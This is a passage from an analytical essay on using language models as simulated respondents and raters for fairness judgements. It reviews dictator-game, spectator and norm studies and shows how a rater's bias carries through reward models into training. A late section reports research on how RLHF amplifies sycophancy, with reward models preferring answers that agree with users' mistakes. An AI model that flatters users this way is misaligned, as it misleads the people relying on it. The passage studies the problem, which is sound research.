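The researchers counted a relationship as reproduced if the simulated correlation had the same sign as the human one and both were statistically significant at the 10% level. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced all three relationships, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini reproduced two, and GPT-4o mini reproduced none in either language. This standard is crude, since GPT-4o's correlation of −0.20 counted as a failure although it almost equals the human figure. The human correlations are also weak, so failing to reproduce them isn't strong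 evidence that a model can't capture differences between countries. The results for family ties are more informative. Six of the eight simulated correlations are larger than the human one, which may mean that the models rely too heavily on a stereotype of generous, family-centred societies.

Patience provides a stricter test because the correlation between a country's average patience and its income per person is strong in the human data, at 0.63. In the models' answers, this correlation ranged from −0.29 to 0.29. Across all six preferences in the survey, GPT-4o did best, reproducing 13 of 35 country-level relationships, while GPT-4o mini reproduced one in local languages. Every model reproduced at least half of the 18 individual-level relationships tested, such as those between preferences and age or gender.

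The models did somewhat better in richer countries. The difference is statistically clear but small: in a country with ten times the income per person, the correlation between real and simulated individuals was only about 0.02 higher. Using local languages didn't obviously help. GPT-4o mini reproduced seven of the 35 country-level relationships in English and one in local languages, but the two runs aren't fully comparable because a programming error in the local-language run discarded answers of zero on the self-rating questions.

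*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* concludes that simulated respondents are not reliable substitutes for representative surveys, though they may help researchers generate hypotheses and test survey designs. That conclusion seems right for countries' average levels of altruism, at least for these models, which all date from 2025 or earlier.

### Agents for small-scale societies

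Age, gender and country give a model little information about a person, and a fuller description of the person's culture might help. González Bonorino and colleagues tried this for six small-scale societies, including the Hadza, the Tsimané and the Orma. They collected web pages about each society and had GPT-4 condense them into a profile of that society's economy, kinship, values and way of life. They then put the profile in GPT-3.5's prompt and told it to answer as a representative member of the society.

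In the dictator game, each of these agents had $10, described as a day's earnings. It answered yes or no to 11 proposed gifts, from nothing to the full $10, rather than choosing an amount itself. It received each proposal 100 times.

| Society | Average gift by real people | Agent agreed to give nothing | Agent agreed to give half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 20–30% | 7 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Tsimané | 41% | 21 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
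| Orma | 40–50% | 11 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

González Bonorino and colleagues conclude that the agents qualitatively resemble real people. Their evidence includes the finding that the Tsimané and Machiguenga agents more often agreed to give nothing than the agent for the Aché, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay. This fits descriptions of the Tsimané and Machiguenga as farmers who cooperate mainly within the family, and of the Aché as people who share their catch equally.

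The comparison with actual gifts is less encouraging. Hadza people gave the least of the three societies in the table, yet the Hadza agent was the least willing of the three agents to give nothing. The mismatch may come from the profile. In the ultimatum game, the Hadza agent's reason for one answer was the culture's emphasis on equality and fairness, which does not predict what Hadza people give to an anonymous partner.

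The agents also agreed to fewer than 3% of the proposals across all six societies and all 11 gifts. A person with $10 has to divide it somehow, even if that means keeping it all, so these answers don't describe a choice that anyone could make. González Bonorino and colleagues describe the agent for the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, as the closest to pure self-interest because it agreed to only 4 of 1,100 proposals. But it refused the proposal to give nothing 99 times out of 100, and a selfish player would always accept that proposal.

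In the ultimatum game, the Hadza agent refused low offers more often than the Tsimané agent, as real Hadza and Tsimané responders did. But the refusal rates were badly wrong. The Tsimané agent refused about 68% of offers between 10% and 30% of the sum, while real Tsimané responders refused none. With six societies, two games, and two roles in one of the games, a few matches in direction are likely by chance. The models may also have learned from published accounts of the original experiments, in which case a match would reflect memory rather than understanding of the culture.

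González Bonorino and colleagues present the agents as a tool for piloting experiments, not as a replacement for participants. They also propose a much better test, in which researchers build an agent for a society that nobody has studied this way, record its choices, and only then run the experiment with people.

### Right on average and wrong in both countries

A model that ranks countries correctly can still get the size of the differences wrong. In an invented example, people give 20% of the sum in Country A and 40% in Country B, and a model forecasts 25% for A and 35% for B. The model ranks the countries correctly, and its average forecast of 30% matches the real average. But its forecast is 5 percentage points too high for A and 5 too low for B, so it predicts only half the real difference between them.

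Researchers can measure compression as a ratio:

c = standard deviation of the forecasts across countries / standard deviation of the observed averages across countries

In the example c is 0.5. A value below 1 means that the model makes countries look too much alike.

Raising or lowering both forecasts by the same amount can't make both accurate. Subtracting 5 points corrects the forecast for A but leaves the one for B 10 points too low. If the model also had an optimistic bias of 12 points, it would forecast 37% and 47%, and subtracting 12 would still leave the original errors of 5 points.

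Stretching the forecasts works in this example, but only because the model has the two countries in the right order. Doubling each forecast's distance from the average of 30% gives 20% and 40%, both correct. If the model had forecast 35% for A and 25% for B, each forecast would have been off by 15 points, and stretching would have increased the error to 20. How easily developers can correct compression therefore depends on whether the model ranks countries correctly by generosity.

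### Everyday norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests how well much newer models capture the size and pattern of these differences. In a survey, more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper, are in each of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Four models then forecast each society's average rating for all 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

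The study covers norms of everyday conduct rather than giving, and a model could be wrong about where people object to flirting but still predict how much money they would leave in an envelope. The study is useful here because it tests whether recent models can predict how societies differ on a subject with plentiful human data.

| Model | Compression ratio | Correlation across societies | Average error in rating |
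|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | −0.44 |

All four models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Their estimates were also only a weak guide to which societies were more permissive. The average errors are negative, which means the models predicted that people would be stricter than they were.

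The size and the pattern have to be considered together. Let r be the correlation, and assume that the model's average over all societies is correct. Its mean squared error, as a multiple of the error from giving every society the same rating, is then

1 + c² − 2rc

For GPT-5 this is 1 + 0.49² − 2 × 0.27 × 0.49, or about 0.98. By this measure, GPT-5's estimates for each society were only about 2% better than ignoring the society. The result is 0.98 for GPT-5.4, 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are rough because they treat averages over 150 combinations as if every combination had the same values.

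Stretching GPT-5's estimates until c equals 1 would raise the figure to 1.46, much worse than treating all societies alike. The error is smallest when c equals r, so a forecaster with this little knowledge should compress its estimates even more than these models do. Compression is therefore partly a sensible response to limited knowledge.

Survey error explains some of the weakness in the correlations, but not most of it. After correcting for sampling noise and for variation in the models' repeated answers, Eriksson and colleagues put the correlations at 0.26 to 0.40. A more serious limitation is that the participants were mostly students and didn't represent their countries. Still, their answers on subjects such as belief in God matched representative surveys fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 across societies. Asking GPT-5 to forecast the answers of university students specifically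 also made almost no difference.

Within a single society, the models spread their ratings over the 150 combinations more widely than people did, so they weren't just avoiding extreme answers. In earlier work on the United States alone, models estimated everyday norms more accurately than most human participants. The weakness is therefore specific to differences between societies, and a model that does very well on American data may still predict those differences poorly.

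Accuracy also depended on the behaviour. The models predicted fairly well where people accept kissing and flirting, but did poorly on ordinary behaviours such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in matters they consider vulgar. If so, models may also be poor at predicting national differences in how people divide money with strangers, since people probably write less about those differences. The study did not test this.

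Estimates were more accurate for more developed societies too. But those societies tended to have more typical norms, and most or all of the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this and for the spread of each society's ratings. The advantage may therefore come from typical norms being easier to estimate rather than from better knowledge of more developed societies.

Using local languages improved the forecasts slightly. The researchers repeated the task in the language of each society's survey for 16 societies and 30 combinations. Correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and compression shrank but did not disappear. Some of the added variation may have been spurious. In a further test with four countries and four languages, the extra differences that appeared in languages other than English matched the real ones better for only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia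 had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the measured difference between them in either English or Arabic.

The third premise is probably true, although neither study directly tests for compression in forecasts of dictator-game giving. The evidence on altruism is mainly about the pattern of differences between countries, and the clearest evidence on the size of those differences is about manners. But models did poorly at telling countries apart in both studies, which used different questions, human data and generations of model, so it would be surprising if they did well on giving. The weak correlations are a bigger obstacle than the compression, because scaling up the differences a model predicts wouldn't correct their pattern.

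A more basic practical problem for simulated feedback may be that prompts for simulated raters, such as the one for Phi-4, often name no country. When Eriksson and colleagues left the society out of their prompt, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. But these default ratings weren't especially close to real Americans' survey ratings. In that comparison, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model.

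## What people do versus what people judge to be fair

The fourth premise is that an error about how people behave is also an error about what raters are supposed to convey. That would be true if people always did what they thought was fair. But if many people keep money they think they should share, GPT-4's optimistic forecasts might describe people's judgements better than their behaviour.

### Rating every possible gift

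*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a way to measure such judgements. Raters read a description of a dictator game and rate how socially appropriate each possible gift is, on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researchers pay them for giving the same rating as other people, so a rater earns most by reporting what people in general think rather than a private opinion. The ratings measure what people agree one ought to do, which may differ from what people usually do.

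Dictators might adjust their ratings to excuse their own gifts. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) checked this with 114 students in Maastricht. A third only rated the gifts, as spectators. The others first played the game for €10, half as dictators and half as recipients, and then rated the gifts. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

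| Gift out of €10 | Spectators | Dictators | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| €2 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| €4 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| €5 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| €6 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| €8 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| €10 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, but with 38 people in each group, the experiment could have missed small ones. Among the dictators, 89% rated keeping everything as very inappropriate. About 35% of dictators kept everything in the experiments behind GPT-4's benchmark, so many of them probably knew that others would disapprove. Even the average gift in dictator games, around 30% of the sum, is close to one that raters find slightly inappropriate. Spectators rated a gift of €3 at −0.07 on average.

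Krupka and Weber explain the gap by assuming that people care about both money and appropriateness. In its simplest form, a person's utility is

U = money kept + g × N

where N is the rating of the gift and g is how much money the person would give up to raise that rating by one point. With the spectators' ratings, keeping €10 is worth 10 − 0.81g and an even split is worth 5 + 0.82g. The even split is better if g is above about €3.07. Below that, keeping everything is best, and no gift in between is ever the best choice. Two people can therefore agree about every rating and still behave in opposite ways, because one has a g of 2 and the other has a g of 4.

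Krupka and Weber estimated that participants would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately. An even split of $10 costs about the same, which may be why people differ so sharply in whether they split evenly. The estimate was fairly stable across experiments, and changes in appropriateness ratings explained most of the changes in behaviour that other theories don't explain well, such as the drop in giving when dictators are also allowed to take. Judgements can therefore help predict behaviour if the forecaster also knows how much people will pay to act on them.

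The ratings also make it unlikely that GPT-4 was simply forecasting what people think is right. Its average forecast of 42.4% is closer to the 50% that raters like best than to the 30.6% that people gave, but it predicted that more people would give everything than would give half. Raters clearly prefer an even split and disagree about giving everything, which 55% of spectators called very appropriate and 32% very inappropriate.

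Raters' own opinions may be less stable than these shared ones. Erkut and colleagues contrast their result with a 2014 study by Rustichini and Villeval, who asked people what they personally thought was fair before and after playing. People who had acted against their earlier views tended to revise those views to fit what they had done. This matters because developers usually ask raters for their own preferences. But the effect may be weaker for raters comparing two answers to a stranger's question, since they have seldom just kept money that could have gone to someone else.

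### Dividing other people's money

Letting people divide money between two others is a more direct way to learn what they think is fair. Economists call these people spectators, in contrast to dictators, who have a stake in the result.

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, a review of this research, give a formula that shows why the stake matters. Leaving out a term for the cost of redistribution, it is

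U = y − w × (y − m)² / (2X)

where X is the total, y is what the person keeps, m is what they consider their fair share and w is the weight they put on fairness. The best choice is to keep m + X/w, or everything if that is more than the total. Suppose someone keeps $700 of a $1,000 bonus. They may believe that $500 is fair and have a w of 5, which leads them to take an extra $200. Or they may believe that $700 is fair and care so much about fairness that they take almost nothing beyond it. The choice alone can't distinguish these people, although they would give a friend different advice. A spectator has no payoff of their own, so the division they choose mostly reveals their view of what is fair.

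Almås and colleagues asked a representative sample of Norwegian 15-year-olds to divide money both as dictators and as spectators. As dictators, each divided 100 kroner (about $10) that they and another participant had earned in equal parts. Every common view of fairness calls for an even split in this case, but on average they gave the other participant more than a quarter and less than half. As spectators, they decided whether to equalise the earnings of two others, one of whom had produced three times as much as the other. Teenagers from poorer and less educated families equalised more often, but they were no more generous as dictators. So even if a model correctly predicted that the two groups would be equally generous, it would be a mistake to infer that they agreed about fairness.

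Age shows a similar pattern. Most Norwegian fifth graders considered equal shares fair regardless of what each person had produced, but from seventh grade on, most thought shares should reflect performance. Selfishness did not change measurably between ages 10 and 18.

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest spectator experiment, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Two workers did a small job online, and one got a $6 bonus. In one version a lottery decided who got it, and in another it went to the more productive worker. Each spectator then chose how to divide the bonus between a real pair of workers. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, the spectator could leave the bonus as it was, move $1.50 of it, or split it evenly. In a third version a lottery again decided who got the bonus, but half of any money the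 spectator moved was lost.

The paper also reports how much inequality people accepted, on a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for one worker keeping the whole bonus. The average was 0.366 when the bonus came from luck and 0.678 when it came from performance. Making redistribution costly raised the average for luck only to 0.417. So people cared much more about how the inequality arose than about the cost of removing it.

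These averages hide disagreement about principles. The researchers distinguish egalitarians, who equalise whether inequality comes from luck or performance; meritocrats, who accept inequality due to performance but not luck; and libertarians, who accept both. Almås and colleagues found about the same share of meritocrats in the United States and Norway, but many more libertarians among Americans and many more egalitarians among Norwegians. Meritocrats were a small group in China, India and many poorer countries. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit*, a press release on the study, adds that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from luck.

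A rater is more like a spectator than a dictator, because the rater has no share in the money being divided. When a user asks how to share a bonus with a colleague who did less of the work, the rater compares two draft answers about a division between other people, usually with some information about who did what. The relevant human evidence is therefore mostly about spectators, and it doesn't support a general preference for equal shares. NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026) reports experiments with more than 7,000 Americans in which spectators accepted a great deal of inequality between a competition's winner and the runner-up. A model that always favored an equal split would match egalitarians but disagree with many other people.

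Raters are only partly like spectators. A spectator's decision determines what real workers earn, while a rater's choice has no visible effect on anyone. Raters also compare whole answers, including their tone, detail and accuracy. Some may take the user's side and prefer advice that gets the user more money over advice they would call fair if they were judging impartially between the two colleagues.

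### Three things a system could learn

Whether a forecasting error matters depends on what developers want a system to learn. They have at least three options: people's choices, their judgements of other people's choices, and their considered preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through.

The best argument for using choices is that people give something up when they make them. Anyone can say they would share, but a dictator who actually gives away $5 has shown how much sharing is worth to them. Choices are also plentiful, and forecasts of them can be checked against what people later do. The objection is that choices mix what people value with temptation, habit and error. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who fail to wear a seatbelt while believing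 that life is priceless. In the dictator game, the main distortion is self-interest. A system that learned fairness from dictators' choices would learn that keeping about 70% of the money is normal, even though dictators themselves rate that as slightly inappropriate.

Judgements of other people's choices involve little self-interest, and the Maastricht ratings suggest that they don't depend on which side of the transaction a person was on. They are also the easiest feedback for raters to give. But a judge who recommends an even split doesn't have to pay for it, so judgements may describe a standard that few people would accept for themselves. Judgements also differ between populations, so developers who learn from them have to decide whose to use. Averaging the judgements of a Norwegian egalitarian and an American libertarian produces a compromise that both may consider unfair.

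Considered preferences are attractive because people don't want a system to learn from their careless answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues showed Americans pairs of life stories, asked which story in each pair they would prefer for themselves, and repeated one pair about four weeks later. People chose the same story only 74% of the time, so a single answer is weak evidence of what someone wants.

Nobody can observe a considered preference. Researchers have to decide which facts to provide, who explains them and when the person has thought for long enough. Different procedures may lead to different conclusions, so there is no independent answer to test a model against. Removing random noise from people's answers is easier, but it isn't a substitute for reflection, because people can be consistently prejudiced.

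Disinterested judgements seem the best practical target for questions of fairness, because researchers can measure them and they are mostly free of the self-interest that distorts choices. The idea of considered preferences is still a good reason to give raters more time and better information. If judgements are the target, the fourth premise fails as a general rule, because a model that mispredicts what dictators do can still correctly predict what spectators think. We need separate evidence to know whether models predict spectators' judgements accurately.

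### How models judge

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared four models from 2024 with people on problems that Herreiner and Puppe used in 2007. In each problem, respondents see a few goods and how much each person values them, then choose the fairest division. One problem has three people, three goods and 5 units of money.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
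|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If A gets the first good, B the second and C the third, their values are 45, 40 and 45. Giving B the 5 units of money makes all three equal. About 55% of people found this solution. GPT-4o proposed it 8% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did. In a problem where the equal solution conflicted with other ideas of fairness, 33% of people chose it. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

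The results changed when the models chose from a list of four or five divisions, most of them based on the answers people had given most often. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama almost never picked it, and Gemini usually preferred the division with the largest total value. In their explanations, the models tended to hand out goods one by one to whoever valued them most, and they often made errors in comparing values, which may explain why composing an answer was harder.

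In simulated feedback, a model chooses from a list, usually of two answers. All four models looked unfit to rate fairness, judging by the divisions they wrote, but GPT-4o and Claude favoured equality when choosing from a list. This is direct evidence that a model's performance on one task can be a poor guide to its judgements on another. It doesn't prove that the two models judged as people do. They picked equality from the list more often than people proposed it when writing their own divisions, so they may have favoured it too strongly.

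Models disagree with one another more when the case involves blame. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 43,200 short stories in which one person helps another at some cost or refuses to. The models were told whether the person in need had a good or bad reputation, and had to say whether the potential helper now deserved a good or bad one. Every model except Llama 2 7B, which is small and old, agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad.

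The models' judgments diverged when the person who needed help had a bad reputation. Many models still judged helping to be good, but some judged anyone who refused to be bad, while others, often the newer versions, judged refusing to be acceptable. Llama 3.3 70B tended to judge helping bad people to be wrong and refusing to be right, while Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no clear rule. Some models' judgments also changed with the setting of the story and, to a lesser extent, with the gender and cultural background suggested by the names.

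Pires and colleagues then simulated a population in which everybody judged others by one model's rule. When everyone shared the same opinion of each person, the rule closest to Llama 3.3's produced cooperation about 96% of the time, compared with about 51% for a rule that ignored the recipient's reputation. When people formed separate opinions, cooperation under Llama 3.3's rule fell almost to zero. Small differences in judgement could therefore have large effects if many people relied on the same model, although the simulation is an extreme case because everyone in it does so.

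The study compared the models with rules from game theory, so it can't show which models' judgments match people's. But 21 models that disagree with each other can't all match the same group of raters. Most of the models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may agree more.

GPT-3.5, an older model, recommended giving more in the dictator game than people actually give or judge appropriate. In *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) had it advise dictators on how much of €10 to give. It recommended €6.44 on average, whereas people give about €3 and the Maastricht raters thought €5 most appropriate. An optimistic model is therefore not always describing people's ideals, because its answers can exceed those too. In the ultimatum game, GPT-3.5 recommended only €4.13, although the risk of refusal is a reason to offer more.

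### What people expect of a model

People may also apply different standards to a model than to each other. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used Krupka and Weber's method with 1,153 people in the United Kingdom. Half rated ways a person could divide £10 with someone else. The other half rated the same divisions when the person had left the decision to a language model.

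People who judged a model's decision and people who judged a person's both rated an even split the most appropriate. But they rated eight of the eleven possible gifts, from nothing up to £7, 0.10 to 0.21 points lower on the scale from −1 to 1 when a model was deciding. The difference was about 0.20 for the even split, and was larger for selfish divisions than for generous ones. Nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the whole £10 when a model was deciding as when a person was.

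In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged decisions in the ultimatum game. They thought it as appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to refuse it. They found it more acceptable to refuse an offer from a model than one from a human, but the difference was clear only for offers of more than half the money. Anger about being exploited would not easily explain this, because such offers favor the recipient. Some participants may dislike having a model make these decisions at all.

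Even exact predictions of how people rate each other's gifts would therefore not fully capture how people want a model to act. Human norms are a good starting point, since the differences are modest and the preferred division is the same. But developers training a model to divide money for its users should ask raters to judge divisions made by a model, because selfish divisions that people tolerate from each other may be less acceptable from a machine.

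### Choosing between lives

The most favourable evidence on models' judgements comes from Abdel Haq and colleagues' study of life stories, which was not about fairness. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of short biographies and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers randomly varied income, age at death, hardship at work and other details, and gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs. None of the human results had been published, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

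GPT-5.4's choices predicted a stranger's choices better than another person's did. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person about 66% of the time (a correlation of 0.33), or about 68% when it reasoned before answering (a correlation of 0.36).

A model that mostly follows the majority will beat a randomly chosen person, who may be in the minority or may not have been paying attention. It doesn't have to know people better than they know themselves. The researchers estimate that people behave as if they were choosing at random about 30% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. After removing this noise, they estimate that 80% of people prefer one life in a typical pair and 20% prefer the other. Even a model that always chose the life that most people preferred would have reached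 a correlation of only about 0.38, so GPT-5.4 was close to the limit.

GPT-5.4 also predicted the size of people's preferences fairly well, which GPT-4 had failed to do when forecasting giving. The researchers calculated how much income each of 28 basic life stories was worth to people and to the model, leaving aside the details they had varied. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's values rose one for one with the human values and explained 84% of the variation in them. Its trade-offs between income and either a longer life or less hardship at work were within 50% of the human ones. With reasoning, it predicted individual choices more accurately but these trade-offs less accurately, with errors of 50% to 150%.

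Some of what Abdel Haq and colleagues found applies to simulated feedback on fairness, because their task also involved choosing between two texts. They found that a recent model can identify a majority's preference on a question without a published answer. Their results also make it less likely that models are simply unable to tell how strongly people care about things. However, people slightly favoured the story they read first, while GPT-5.4 without reasoning favoured the second about five times as strongly. Developers who use a model to compare answers should therefore show it each pair in both orders.

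The main finding doesn't carry over as easily to judgments of fairness. Choosing a life for oneself involves no conflict with another person, so the task doesn't separate what people want from what they think is fair. The participants were all American, and the spectator experiments show that views of fairness differ a great deal between countries. Recent models were also poor at predicting how everyday norms differ between societies. Giving GPT-5.4 each person's age, sex and family situation, and even their answers to questions about risk, money and altruism, didn't meaningfully improve its predictions. For the $1,000 bonus, it might be able to predict what most Americans would recommend, but not who would disagree.

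### Where behaviour matters and where judgement does

Some uses require accurate forecasts of behaviour. Suppose a charity asks a model to plan a fund that depends on voluntary gifts. If the model forecasts that people will give 42% of a windfall and they give 31%, the fund will be more than a quarter short, even if the model correctly predicts what donors consider right. The same applies to any arrangement that works only if people comply, such as an honesty box or an agreement to share the cost of a road. Fehr and Wu (2026) point out that fairness affects such arrangements even when only some people care about it, because workers work less hard after a pay cut they consider unfair, and citizens punish those who don't contribute.

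Other uses, such as rating answers about fair shares or drafting principles for a system to follow, require a model to predict what disinterested people would approve of. An error about how much people give in dictator games does no harm in these uses unless it also affects that prediction. Forecasts of support for a policy also depend, at least partly, on predicting what people judge to be fair. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, studied people in the United States and five European countries, and found that support for taxes and transfers differed greatly between people whose choices in games were egalitarian, meritocratic or libertarian.

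Many practical questions depend on both what people judge to be fair and what they will do. A government designing a tax has to know whether voters will consider it fair and whether they will pay it. A user splitting a $1,000 bonus with a colleague may ask for a judgement of what share would be fair, then for a forecast of whether the colleague would accept $300. A model that overestimates human generosity could give good advice on the first question but bad advice on the second.

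## How a forecasting error changes the values that are learned

The fifth premise is that a simulated rater's error passes through training into the values that a system learns. This is true of only some errors, because the rule that turns comparisons into rewards cancels certain biases completely. The training that follows can make other biases much larger.

### What a reward model learns from a biased rater

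Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry rule. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is a logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit a reward model by using this function to infer rewards from how often raters pick each answer.

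Only the difference between the two answers' rewards affects which one is picked, so a bias that adds the same amount to both cancels out. A simulated rater that overrated every answer about money by 2 points would make the same picks between those answers as an unbiased one. A generally rosy view of people therefore does harm only when it favours one answer over the other.

Take the $1,000 bonus again, and let g be the amount, in hundreds of dollars, that an answer recommends for the colleague who did less of the work. Suppose that human raters' rewards follow

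r = q + w × g

where w is their weight on generosity and q covers everything else about the answer, such as clarity. If simulated raters add a bias b for every $100, their rewards follow r = q + (w + b) × g. A reward model trained on their picks will learn a weight close to w + b, and nothing in the picks separates the two parts.

Suppose the human weight is −0.5 per $100 given to the colleague and the bias is 0.8. Answer A recommends $500 for the colleague, answer B recommends $300, and they are otherwise equally good. For human raters, the difference in reward between A and B is −0.5 × 2 = −1, so 27% prefer A. The bias raises the simulated raters' weight to +0.3, which makes the difference 0.6, so 65% of them prefer A. The reward model trained on simulated feedback therefore ranks A, the equal split, first, although most people would rank it second.

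Collecting more simulated comparisons makes the problem worse by giving the developer much more confidence in the wrong sign. With 100 comparisons of this kind, a 95% confidence interval for the learned weight would typically run from about 0.1 to 0.5. With 10,000, it would run from about 0.28 to 0.32. Both intervals exclude the true value of −0.5.

The learned weight has the wrong sign whenever b has the opposite sign to w and is larger in magnitude. The learned preference between two answers, A and B, is reversed when b × (g(A) − g(B)) has the opposite sign to the true difference in reward and is larger in magnitude. Here the bias adds 1.6 to answer A's reward, which is enough to reverse the preference in any pair of this kind where between 50% and 83% of human raters prefer the less generous answer, but not where 90% do.

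A forecasting error can reverse which answer is preferred even when the learned weight has the correct sign. Suppose people give generosity a weight of +0.5, but the error raises the learned weight to 1.3. If answer A is 2 points more generous than answer B but contains a mistake that lowers its score by 2 points, human raters put A 1 point behind B, while the simulated raters put it 0.6 ahead. The reward model correctly favors generosity but gives it too much weight, so it ranks the flawed answer higher.

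Random mistakes instead shrink the learned weight, without changing its sign as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of their simulated labels at random to imitate human variability. Doing the same to the human raters in the example would raise the share preferring the equal split from 27% to 38%, and the learned weight would shrink from −0.5 to about −0.24. The skimming and forgetting that Shi and colleagues describe in human raters may cause mostly random mistakes, and more data helps against these.

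We can calculate what a system would learn from GPT-4's forecasts if it treated them as records of people's choices, although we can't calculate b from a forecasting error. In the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry rule to several options, the difference in reward between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares of the choices.

| Comparison | Difference in reward, from people's choices | Difference in reward, from GPT-4's forecasts |
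|---|---|---|
| Give half rather than nothing | −0.29 | −0.35 |
| Give everything rather than nothing | −1.41 | −0.03 |
| Give everything rather than half | −1.11 | +0.32 |

These figures use the 41 experiments for which Capraro and colleagues could compare whole distributions. The system would learn roughly the right preference between an even split and keeping everything. But it would also learn that people would rather give a stranger the whole sum than half of it, which is badly wrong. The calculation treats different people as one noisy chooser, and simulated raters don't produce data in this form. Still, it suggests that an error like GPT-4's would affect how a system values self-sacrifice much more than its view of fair shares.

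### From reward to behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens to a bias in the reward when developers train the language model on it. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

(original probability) × exp(k × reward)

where k is larger when the developer optimises harder and penalises departures from the original model less.

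In the bonus example, suppose that the original model recommends the equal split and the $700/$300 split equally often. With k at 1, the model trained on the biased reward recommends the equal split 65% of the time, the same share as among the simulated raters. With k at 4, training amplifies that majority to 92%. Training on the unbiased reward, which reflects human feedback, would instead reduce the share to about 2% at the same k.

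Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for any measurable trait of an answer. Training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with exp(k × reward) among the original model's answers. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the size of the change is also proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is how often the original model shows the trait. Training can therefore most change the traits that the original model shows some of the time, such as equal splits in the example.

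They also relate the reward to the raters' choices. If people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry rule and the optimisation is weak, training's effect on a trait depends on the trait's average log-odds of winning, over all pairs in which only one answer has it. (The log-odds of a choice is the difference in reward that would explain it.) Even if generous answers win nine pairs with 60% of the vote each, getting only 1% in a tenth pair makes the average slightly negative, and training will make generosity a little less common. A simulated rater that slightly favours generosity in ordinary cases but strongly rejects absurd self-sacrifice might therefore do no net harm.

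Their experiments concern sycophancy. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. The reward model's average preference therefore predicted whether optimisation would make answers more or less sycophantic. The theorems would apply equally to generosity, but these results don't show how biased reward models are about generosity.

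### When an error changes a decision

Forecasts can also do harm without being used in training, if someone acts on them. Suppose a housing cooperative wants to replace a compulsory repair charge with voluntary gifts from each member's annual rebate. The gifts will cover repairs only if they average at least 35% of the rebate. If members would give the same share as people did in the dictator-game benchmark, the plan looks workable at GPT-4's forecast of 42.4%, but at the observed average of 30.6% the gifts would fall about an eighth short of what the cooperative needs.

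The forecast leads to the wrong decision only when the threshold lies between 30.6% and 42.4%. If the repairs needed only 20%, the decision would still be right, because both figures are above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the cooperative would reject the rule either way.

A forecast is accurate enough for a decision if acting on it leads to the same choice as acting on the true figure, or to a choice that is worse by no more than the decision maker can accept. A threshold of 31% would lead to the wrong choice here, but the fund would fall short by less than half a percentage point.

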